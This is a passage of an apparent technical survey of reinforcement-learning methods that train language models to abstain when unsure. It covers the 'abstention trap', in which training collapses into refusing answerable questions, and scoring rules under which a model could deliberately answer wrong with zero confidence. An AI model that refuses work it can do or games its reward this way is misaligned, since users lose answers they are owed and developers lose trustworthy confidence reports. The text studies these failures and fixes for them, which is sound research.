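The wording of the abstentions is consistent with this. The researchers read 44 of them. In 59%, the model referred to effort or time, with phrases like "This is taking too long". In another 23% it called the puzzle too hard, and only 14% came after reasoning that had reached a contradiction. A model's stated reason for stopping isn't necessarily the real one, but an abstention that follows a long calculation may reflect the length of the calculation more than the chance of a correct answer.

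Asking the λ = 1 model again turned many of its abstentions into correct answers. When the researchers gave it each puzzle up to 64 times and kept its first answer, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstention fell to 0.5%. For every hundred puzzles, 19 abstentions became answers, about 15 of them correct. The gain on MATH was smaller. With up to 16 attempts, the λ = 1 model reached 90.3% accuracy, using an average of 1.43 attempts per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model reached 91.1% but used about eleven times as much computation.

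Retrying works for puzzles because a new attempt can take a different route to the solution. It would probably help much less when the model lacks a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, because another attempt mainly gives it another chance to guess. Coverage lost on reasoning problems is therefore easier to recover than coverage lost on factual ones.

The heaviest penalties made training less stable. Around step 80, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that rate had fallen back to about 10%. Its final error rate is unclear, because *Honesty over Accuracy* reports it as below 1% in one place and 10% to 15% in another.

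The λ = 20 model never recovered and abstained on every puzzle, which earns 0. The λ = 10 model would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle at λ = 20, so abstaining on everything was not the best available policy even under the reward that produced it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several groups have run into an "abstention trap" in training.

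## How an error penalty in training can end in refusing everything

One of the logic-puzzle models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained ended up abstaining on every puzzle, although it could have earned more reward by answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, by Xujun Che, Yuchen Yuan and two co-authors, explains how this can happen. Che and colleagues accept the threshold rule for a rational test-taker, but training can miss the best policy because it changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the reward from the model's current position. They prove that under three conditions these small steps lead a model to abstain on almost everything, including questions it nearly always gets right.

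### The KL anchor

Reinforcement learning usually includes a term that holds the model near its starting point. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Training subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. Che and colleagues call this term the KL anchor and give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

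The anchor doesn't stop a model that answers nearly everything from becoming one that answers nothing, partly because its penalty for complete refusal is limited. If the model starts out answering 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them amounts to a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, from the starting model. At β = 0.001, that subtracts 0.002 points per question, while a wrong answer under a heavy error penalty can lose whole points. In one calculation, using a model calibrated to public leaderboard results, β would have to exceed about 0.12 before the starting behavior scored better than complete refusal.

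The other reason is that the anchor's pull fades as the model moves away.

### One factor in both forces

Suppose the model first decides whether to answer and then what to say. The first decision is the gate, and g is the probability that the model answers. Training acts on the log-odds v = ln(g/(1 − g)). A small change in v changes g by g(1 − g) times as much. This factor is largest, at 1/4, when g is one half, and it is almost zero when g is near 0 or 1.

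An answer earns (1 + λ)q − λ points on average. The reward therefore pushes the log-odds with a force of

g(1 − g) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

and the KL anchor pulls them back towards their starting value, v₀, with a force of

g(1 − g) × β × (v₀ − v)

Both contain the factor g(1 − g). The term v₀ − v grows as v moves away from v₀, like the pull of a stretched spring, but the factor in front of it shrinks much faster.

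Take a training set in which the model would get 80% of the questions right a quarter of the time and the other 20% right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question earns −3.125 points on average and answering an easy one earns +0.725, so answering everything earns −2.355 points per question. If one gate serves all the questions, starts at 88% and has an anchor with β = 0.001, the two forces look like this:

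| Probability of answering | g(1 − g) | Push towards abstaining | Pull of the anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.023 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |

In practice, the anchor never balances the opposing force. It would do so only after v had fallen by 2,355, when the probability of answering would be effectively zero.

A penalty on the distance between the new weights and the old ones would keep pulling the model back, because it doesn't contain the factor g(1 − g). Measuring the KL divergence from the frozen copy to the current model would also work, because that quantity grows without limit as the model stops answering. Standard practice measures it in the opposite direction, where the pull fades.

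### Three conditions for collapse

The first condition is that answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the model's accuracy on the training questions is below the correctness threshold. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, so a model that gets 70% right meets the condition.

The second is that the questions share a readout, meaning that the model uses the same mechanism to decide whether to answer each one. If each question had its own gate, the reward would close the gates on hard questions and open them on easy ones. Che and colleagues simulated this case, and the model ended with the best possible coverage, 25.9%. With one shared gate, the easy questions in my example push it open with a force of 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145, and the hard ones push it shut with a force of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5. The closing force is larger, so the model learns to refuse the easy questions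 too.

Their theorem covers a case between these two. The gate reads a confidence signal that stays between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a gain and adds the same offset for every question. Training lowers the offset because most questions lose points. The model could still keep answering the easy questions by raising the gain, which would widen the gap between confident and unconfident cases. But updates to the gain also contain the factor g(1 − g), so once the gate has nearly closed, the gain grows only with the logarithm of training time.

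The third condition is that the model can abstain during training. An abstention scores 0 whether or not the model knew the answer, so a model that always abstains gets no information about what it would have scored by answering. In the class of models analyzed, removing any one of the three conditions prevents the collapse.

### Rising reward, falling coverage

The model in the example starts at an average reward of about −2.07. The average rises to −0.02 by the time the gate has closed to 1%, and it approaches 0 as the model stops answering altogether. The best possible policy, answering only the easy questions, would earn +0.145. The collapse therefore produces more than nine-tenths of the possible gain in reward, and a developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement.

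The shared factor determines the shape of the curve. Let L be the average loss per question, 2.355 × g in the example. When g is small, the log-odds fall at a rate of about L, so g and L both fall at a fractional rate of about L. This means L falls at a rate of about L². It therefore shrinks like 1/t, where t is training time, so ten times as much training leaves a tenth of the loss. Che and colleagues prove this law for their bounded gate, up to logarithmic factors, and show that the timing of the collapse hardly depends on β when β is small.

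The near-zero plateau is temporary. As the gain slowly rises, a growing share of the model's few remaining answers go to easy questions. Eventually those answers earn points on average and the gate reopens. In the main simulation, the average reward turned positive at a time of about 11,500, but a model that always took its more likely option did not start answering again until sometime between 30,000 and 50,000.

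### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

The collapse law above applies to basic policy-gradient training, which does not rescale rewards. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels λ when answers are rare.

Suppose a group has eight responses and only one of them is an answer. The other seven are abstentions with a reward of 0.

| The one answer | Reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
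| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 100 | −100 | −12.5 | 33.1 | −2.65 |

The advantage is +√7 or −√7 whatever the penalty, because a larger penalty increases the wrong answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion. A general formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) for groups with two reward values gives the same √7 when one response in eight is correct. In groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The abstention and the wrong answer in TruthRL's example would therefore have advantages of +1 and −1 even if the penalty for an error were 100 points.

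The average push on a lone answer is therefore q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7, which changes sign at q = 1/2. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 intends the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but the update on a lone answer favors answering any question the model gets right more than half the time. At q = 0.7, for instance, an answer loses 0.65 points on average under the stated rule, yet GRPO still pushes the model towards answering.

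The penalty has an effect again when a group contains several answers. In a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the correct and wrong answers have advantages of +0.92 and −2.59 at λ = 4.5, and +2 and −2 at λ = 1. So on a question with q between 0.5 and 0.82, the update discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. If each question has its own gate, the model settles at roughly one answer per group. The abstention rate on these questions then depends on the group size, which is unrelated to how much an error matters.

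This could explain why the penalties in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments mostly had the intended effect on mathematics problems. Even their most cautious model answered those problems about two-thirds of the time, so few groups would have contained only one answer.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the difference between the three methods to how they treat the standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO skips the division. In the group of eight, a lone correct answer then has an advantage of +0.875 and a lone wrong one −3.94, which balance at q = 0.82. The collapse still happens, because the basic 1/t law applies to Dr. GRPO too. GRPO's division only speeds up the early part of the collapse, with the loss shrinking like 1/t² until answers become rare.

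Discarding uninformative groups doesn't help either. When the probability of answering is 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer, so all their rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. DAPO discards these groups and samples new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's average effect per sampled response unchanged. In this case, each update needs about 125 times as many responses.

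### Simulations and language models

The simulations used equal numbers of questions with q = 0.9 and q = 0.2, and the model initially answered about 88% of them. With λ = 4.5, the trained model answered nothing at any of three levels of self-knowledge, though at the highest level the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, below the average accuracy of 55%, and the model did not end up refusing everything.

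Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions, four-fifths of which it got right 15% to 35% of the time and the rest at least 90% of the time. They limited its first word to a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. The training method did not divide by the standard deviation.

On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was 0.00002 or less. The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each easy question 256 times, it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average.

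A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is good evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones in the collapsed runs. At the end of those runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the anchor's gradient was below 0.0000000002, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

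The 7B version of the same model started out differently. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, so it wasn't overconfident. It still collapsed into refusing almost everything within ten updates, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates. Between roughly updates 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions.

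That is a single run, and none of the three 1.5B runs recovered within 8,000 updates. A recovery after 6,000 updates would also come too late for many projects, since the other studies of collapse below trained for 100 to 120 updates.

The test of the erased penalty was narrower, since it trained only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen 1.5B model. As predicted, the size of λ did not affect the push when answers were rare. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which this effect began by a factor of 3.79, against a predicted 4. Nobody has yet shown in a fully trained model that the threshold moves to one half.

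### Collapse with ordinary refusals

A forced choice between two symbols is an artificial way to abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) let Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct write "I don't know" as its final answer to school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

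They trained it for 100 steps at several multiples of that penalty, without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Penalty | Threshold | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (a quarter of break-even) | 37% | 2 | Abstained on 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 (0.8 times) | 65% | 1 | Abstained on 3% |
| 2.9 (1.25 times) | 75% | 1 | Answered 94% |
| 9.4 (4 times) | 90% | 2 | Abstained on at least 99% |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.9, answering everything lost points at first, but the model kept answering. Its accuracy on the training problems rose past 75% within 40 steps, and answering began to gain points. At 9.4, accuracy reached 77% and 80%, short of the 90% needed to gain points, before the model stopped answering.

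Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving at the task and giving up on it. Their account would also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues saw one puzzle model abstain heavily early on and then recover, while another, with a higher penalty, never did. It suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logical proofs, where the model could make a claim without proving it. When they trained a model on generous rewards for proofs and then cut the reward, it stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. The same model fell to between 4% and 15% honest when trained on the lower reward from the start. They haven't tried the schedule on abstention.

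Even training with a light penalty can end in refusing everything. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, equivalent to λ = 1. They also set a KL weight of 0.2, much higher than usual, though training programs scale this term differently. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of factual questions with an answer key as the grader, four of six runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to every question.

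The untrained model scored 50.7 out of 100 on new questions from that set, and refusing all of them would have scored 50. Since the answer key sometimes rejects correct answers, answering everything probably lost points in training, which again meets the first condition.

Another of their experiments shows how refusal spreads between questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strict language model as the grader. Of the 750 training questions, 12 asked for former-state capitals that the model already knew, and the grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

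The same model kept answering questions about present-day capitals. So a real model's gate can apparently separate kinds of question fairly sharply, which a single shared confidence signal would not allow. This probably limits how often training makes a model refuse everything. Losing a whole category of known answers is still bad, though, and it barely affects average accuracy and abstention rates.

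### Always answering and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Users then set a threshold and withhold answers with confidence below it.

Two rewards train the model. The first is the Brier rule, a proper score, which means an honest report gets the highest average. It gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. If the chance q of a correct answer is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, reporting 1 scores 0.70 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75. The push on the report is proportional to q − c and doesn't contain g(1 − g), so it fades only as the report becomes accurate.

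The second reward is for being correct. Without it, the proper score could reward a deliberate error more than an honest attempt. A model with q = 0.3 that reports 0.3 earns 0.79 points on average, but it could earn a full point by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. If a correct answer earns 2 extra points, the honest attempt averages 1.39 points and the deliberate error still earns 1. They prove that the extra reward has to exceed one point to rule out this trick for every value of q.

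In the simulations the repair came close to the best possible coverage at λ = 4.5:

| Model's self-knowledge | Best possible coverage | Abstaining as an action | Reporting confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

The 1.5B model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% over three runs, and its overall accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The accuracy gains are surprisingly large for questions that a model has to answer from memory. Yue and Vance found that reinforcement learning made their models memorize rewarded answers and corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, so memorization may account for part of these gains.

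In these runs, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal activations. That component was the weak point in the 1.5B model, since it started out withholding answers to more than half of the questions that the model got right over 90% of the time. This training hasn't been tested with confidence that the model states in words.

The design has a practical advantage even where collapse isn't a danger. One trained model can serve a pub quiz at a 50% threshold and a pharmacy at 95%, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues had to train a new model for each penalty. It gives up on teaching the model itself when to say "I don't know", since a program makes that decision afterwards. (Other researchers have trained confidence in similar ways, which the next section covers.)

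### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL trained models with a penalty on wrong answers and an ordinary abstention option, and the models kept answering. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because TruthRL uses λ = 1, so its intended threshold is already one half and there is no larger penalty for GRPO to cancel. They also think answering everything probably didn't lose points on TruthRL's training questions, which came with retrieved documents.

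The published figures support that second point, at least for Llama. Before training, Llama got about 49% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong when the prompt included documents, so answering earned a slightly positive reward on average.

The results without documents are harder to reconcile. Across the four test sets, the untrained Qwen model was wrong nearly three times as often as it was right, yet after training with the ternary reward it still answered about 31% of the questions. Three of those sets weren't used for training, but a model with that error rate would surely be a candidate for collapse. Che and colleagues reasonably warn that average reward would also rise in a collapsing run, but that doesn't apply here because Wei and colleagues published the abstention rates as well.

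Training can also collapse into abstention at λ = 1. *KARL* (2026) reports an irreversible collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and the runs by Yue and Vance collapsed at the same threshold.

The most likely reason for the difference is that real models can tell which questions are easy or hard for them better than the theory assumes. The paper says its proof doesn't cover an ordinary Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The proof requires separate parameters for the refusal and for the content of the answer, while a Transformer uses the same parameters for both. The experiments used ordinary Transformers, but only two sizes of one model family, with a mix of questions chosen to meet the first condition.

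They also estimate that training at λ = 1 would initially push at least 33 of the models in the first AA-Omniscience results towards refusal, because those models scored below zero. The estimate covers only the first steps of training and assumes that each model declines questions strictly according to its confidence.

So a model whose average accuracy is below the threshold seems to be at risk of refusing everything, but not certain to. The mathematics model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 kept answering most problems, even though the accuracy of the version trained without a penalty was slightly below the 91% threshold. A developer can measure average accuracy q before training and choose λ below q/(1 − q), which would have kept all six of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs out of danger. If the application needs a higher threshold than that allows, the evidence favors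 training at the lower penalty and applying the stricter threshold afterwards.

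## Rewards that adapt to the question or to the model's confidence

A fixed reward for abstaining, such as the 0 in the ternary reward that Wei and colleagues used, is the same for a question the model gets right nine times in ten as for one it always gets wrong. GRPO then has to distinguish these cases by comparing responses within each group, which can work badly when most groups contain no correct answer. Three methods from 2026, KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL, therefore vary the reward for abstaining by question. Other researchers let the user decide how careful the model should be, by training it either to report its confidence or to meet an accuracy target in the prompt.

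### KARL: one correct answer in eight

*KARL*, by Cheng Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, offers a simple explanation for why the ternary reward collapses early. They sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions. A group of responses provides a training signal about abstaining only if it mixes abstentions with other responses, and most of the mixed groups contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In these groups, GRPO gives abstentions a positive advantage as long as they earn even slightly more than wrong answers. Early in training, GRPO therefore reinforces abstention in most of the mixed groups.

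Gao and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Llama on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, so every response earned the same reward and learning stopped. With batches of 128 or 256, accuracy also dropped early, but less severely.

KARL decides the reward after looking at the whole group:

- If at least one of the eight responses is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
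- If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

Under GRPO, this is equivalent to using the binary reward for groups with a correct answer and the ternary reward for groups without one. In groups without one, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether an abstention earns 0 or +1.

Suppose the eight responses to a question are one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions. The advantages are:

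| Response | Fixed ternary reward | KARL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.89 | +2.65 |
| Abstention | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | −1.13 | −0.38 |

The ternary reward favors abstaining here, but KARL discourages abstaining because KARL treats a single correct answer as proof that the model can answer the question.

That is a lenient test. Suppose the model's answers are right with probability q and the other seven responses are all answers. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷, while an answer earns +1 with probability q. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, answering is better when q is above about 20%. If only one of the other seven is an answer, the cut-off rises to 50%, and if none is, abstaining always earns +1. So with KARL's reward alone, a model could still get stuck in a habit of refusing.

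Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives no advantage to abstentions in groups without a correct answer. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. They trained on 19,200 questions, and a larger Llama model graded the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on new questions from NaturalQuestions:

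| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 94.0% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 100% | 56% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 46.4% | 75% |
| KARL's reward without the first stage | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0% | 72% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 59.4% | 72% |

KARL's headline result, 38.6 points fewer hallucinations and 4.0 points more accuracy, is relative to the untrained model. Compared with binary training, KARL gave 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. This is still clearly better than abstaining at random, which would have lost about 23 correct answers per hundred at the same coverage.

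Compared with the fixed ternary reward, KARL answered 13 more questions per hundred and got 60% of these extra answers right. This raises the score if an error loses one point and lowers it if an error loses more than 1.5. KARL's reward itself seems to contribute little, since without the first training stage the results were close to those of the ternary reward. Most of the gain came from training the model to answer before training it to abstain. But when the first stage used only binary rewards, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

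The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are less favorable to KARL. On the same test, KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the fixed ternary reward. Only 43% of KARL's extra answers were right, so its net score was lower, 2.1 against 6.8. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first because they use a reliability score from earlier work that gives more credit for answering.

### TIAR: correcting the advantage

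Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the sampled responses to measure how hard a question is. For each group they compute p̂, the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers, leaving out abstentions. They then adjust the advantage of the abstentions:

adjusted advantage = advantage + s × (1 − 2p̂)

The strength s is 1 in the main experiments. The correction is +1 if every attempted answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right.

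In the group of eight above, one of four attempted answers is correct, so p̂ is 0.25 and the correction is +0.5. The abstentions' advantage rises from +0.38 to +0.88, and the other advantages stay the same. So TIAR pushes the model towards abstaining on a question where KARL pushes it towards answering. If each error loses one point, abstaining is the better choice, because an answer that is correct a quarter of the time loses half a point on average. Pushing the model towards answering, as KARL does, makes sense if the model may still learn the answer.

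Giving abstentions a reward of 1 − 2p̂ would be simpler, but it would also change the group mean and standard deviation. In the example, the correct answer's advantage would fall from +1.89 to +1.26, so training would reinforce rare correct answers less on the hard questions where they matter most. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary ternary reward.

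However, TIAR may make collapse more likely. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, it adds a full point to the abstentions' advantage, which is already positive, and Gao and colleagues blame such groups for the collapse. Pan and colleagues saw no collapse, but they trained for only 20 updates on 656 questions.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on AbstentionBench, 20 datasets covering questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines how often a model's abstentions were warranted with how often it abstained when it should have. On Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the ternary reward in 17 of 31 subsets and higher accuracy in 11 of 24. Average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the ternary reward.

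That is close to what a coin toss would give. Each result also comes from one training run, and a strength of 0.3 did worse than both 0 and 0.5, which looks more like noise between runs than a real effect. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best abstention F1 in five of six categories, but in the results for one dataset per category, Llama with TIAR ranks first alone in only one category. They don't report how many answerable questions the models declined, so coverage is unknown.

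### AWA-RL: search agents

A search agent is a model that can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. It has an extra incentive to refuse, because saying "not enough information" takes far less work than searching several times. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) for these agents.

They first train a model without rewarding abstention and measure p, its success rate on each training question. In the main training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns

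1 − p^γ − batch penalty

where p counts as at least 0.05. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive.

If the model performs as estimated and the penalty is zero, answering a question with p = 0.5 earns 0.5 on average. Abstaining also earns 0.5 if γ is 1, but only 0.13 if γ is 0.2, so the model should answer at the lower γ. For a question with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 and answering earns 0.05 on average. Answering is better when p is above about 25% at γ = 0.2, and above 50% at γ = 1.

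The batch penalty keeps the overall abstention rate near the rate that the estimates imply. Suppose the estimates imply abstaining in 20% of responses, but the model abstains in 60%. That is halfway from 20% to 100%, so the reward for abstaining moves halfway from its normal value to −1. On the question with p = 0.5, it falls from 0.13 to −0.44, which is worse than the reward for a wrong answer. If the model abstains too rarely, the reward moves towards +1 instead. The penalty has to act early, because once every response in a group is an abstention, there are no answers to compare them with.

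Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions that require several linked facts, with Wikipedia as the source. Before this, the model had learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model. A separate reward for citing the right documents continued to teach it to search. The table gives averages over three test sets, as percentages of all questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
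| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL removed 15.7 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 2.3 correct ones, so only about an eighth of its new abstentions replaced correct answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 left nearly the same number of errors and gave about four fewer correct answers. The advantage shrinks with more abstention. Interpolating between the fixed rewards suggests that AWA-RL gives about one more correct answer per hundred at γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, a difference that could easily be noise.

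The averages obscure a large loss on one test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where coverage fell from 97% to 66% and accuracy from 59.1% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two sets.

The adaptive reward mattered more for a model that hadn't first learned to search from examples. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, that model abstained on 99.9% of questions. A rational test-taker would answer whenever the chance of being right exceeded 5%, but GRPO reinforces abstentions over errors, however small the difference in reward. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, the model got 45.9% right and 29.5% wrong, compared with 49.3% right and 49.0% wrong when abstaining had no reward.

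### Rewarding honest confidence

All three methods fix the model's caution during training. The always-answer training that Che and colleagues propose avoids this by having the model report its confidence, so that a program can withhold doubtful answers later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to state a confidence in words after reasoning about a question. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

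correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A lower Brier score is better.

Suppose a model answers with 80% confidence. It earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if it is right and −0.8² = −0.64 if it is wrong. If it reported 10% instead, it would earn 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

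To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability q of being correct. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals q. The square is essential because, if the penalty were the absolute difference between c and correctness, the average penalty at q = 0.6 would be 0.48 for an honest report and 0.40 for a claim of certainty, so the model would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

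If the model reports its confidence honestly, its total reward averages q − q(1 − q) = q², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Che and colleagues guard against a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence. Doing so earns 0 here, which is worse than q² whenever q is above zero. But the difference is tiny on hard questions (0.01 at q = 0.1), which is a reason to make correctness worth more than one point, as they do.

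The logarithmic score, another common measure, also makes honest reporting optimal, but it is vulnerable to this trick. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model could then answer wrongly on purpose with near-zero confidence, and attributes this to the score having no upper limit. But the penalty for ordinary doubt is large enough to cause the problem. If a correct answer earns one point, an honest attempt at q = 0.3 scores 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error scores about 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever q is below about 65%.

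Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method improved it and achieved strong accuracy both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Their models also did better than separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards. Large classifiers could judge an answer from the solution alone, but smaller ones benefited from reading the model's reasoning about its uncertainty. The 2026 conference version of *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that weighting several sampled answers by their stated confidence improves accuracy.

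*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward for the final answer and also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, 2026) studies forecasting, where a model must always give a probability, so abstention doesn't arise. The model's Brier score matched those of a frontier model and an estimator that used tabular data. The market's forecasts were slightly better, which Singh attributes to live information from the games.

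### RLEC: one model for every threshold

When a model reports its confidence, a program has to decide from that report whether to abstain. In RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), He and colleagues instead train the model to make this decision itself, given a correctness threshold t in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on random penalties barely reacted to them, and RLEC addresses this problem.

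Mohamadi et al. suspected that a single model lacked the capacity to handle every penalty, but He et al. blame the training method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the size of the penalty in any group with only two different rewards. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, and doubling the group size to 16 didn't help. RLEC leaves out the division.

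That creates a new problem, because the penalty for an error at a 90% threshold is 9 points, and such errors then dominate the updates. RLEC scales the rewards down at high thresholds:

- A correct answer earns (1 − t)^b.
- A wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b − 1).
- An abstention earns 0.

During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1. At t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns −9 at the start. By the end, a correct answer earns 0.1 and an error earns −0.9. The ratio of the two rewards and the threshold stay the same.

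If a model would get a question right 70% of the time, answering it earns 0.7 − t on average at the end of training. That is +0.2 at a 50% threshold and −0.2 at a 90% threshold, so the model should answer at the first threshold and abstain at the second. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout, the differences between thresholds were too weak for the model to learn from. With b fixed at 0, the model learned them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

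They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them competition mathematics and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts. The thresholds in training ranged from 0 to 90%. They tested the models on eight benchmarks. For the smaller model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points below the 90% target.

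With t = 0, the models answered about as accurately as models trained with a binary reward (52.4% against 52.3% for the larger model, averaged over the benchmarks). RLEC therefore doesn't seem to reduce the models' ability to answer.

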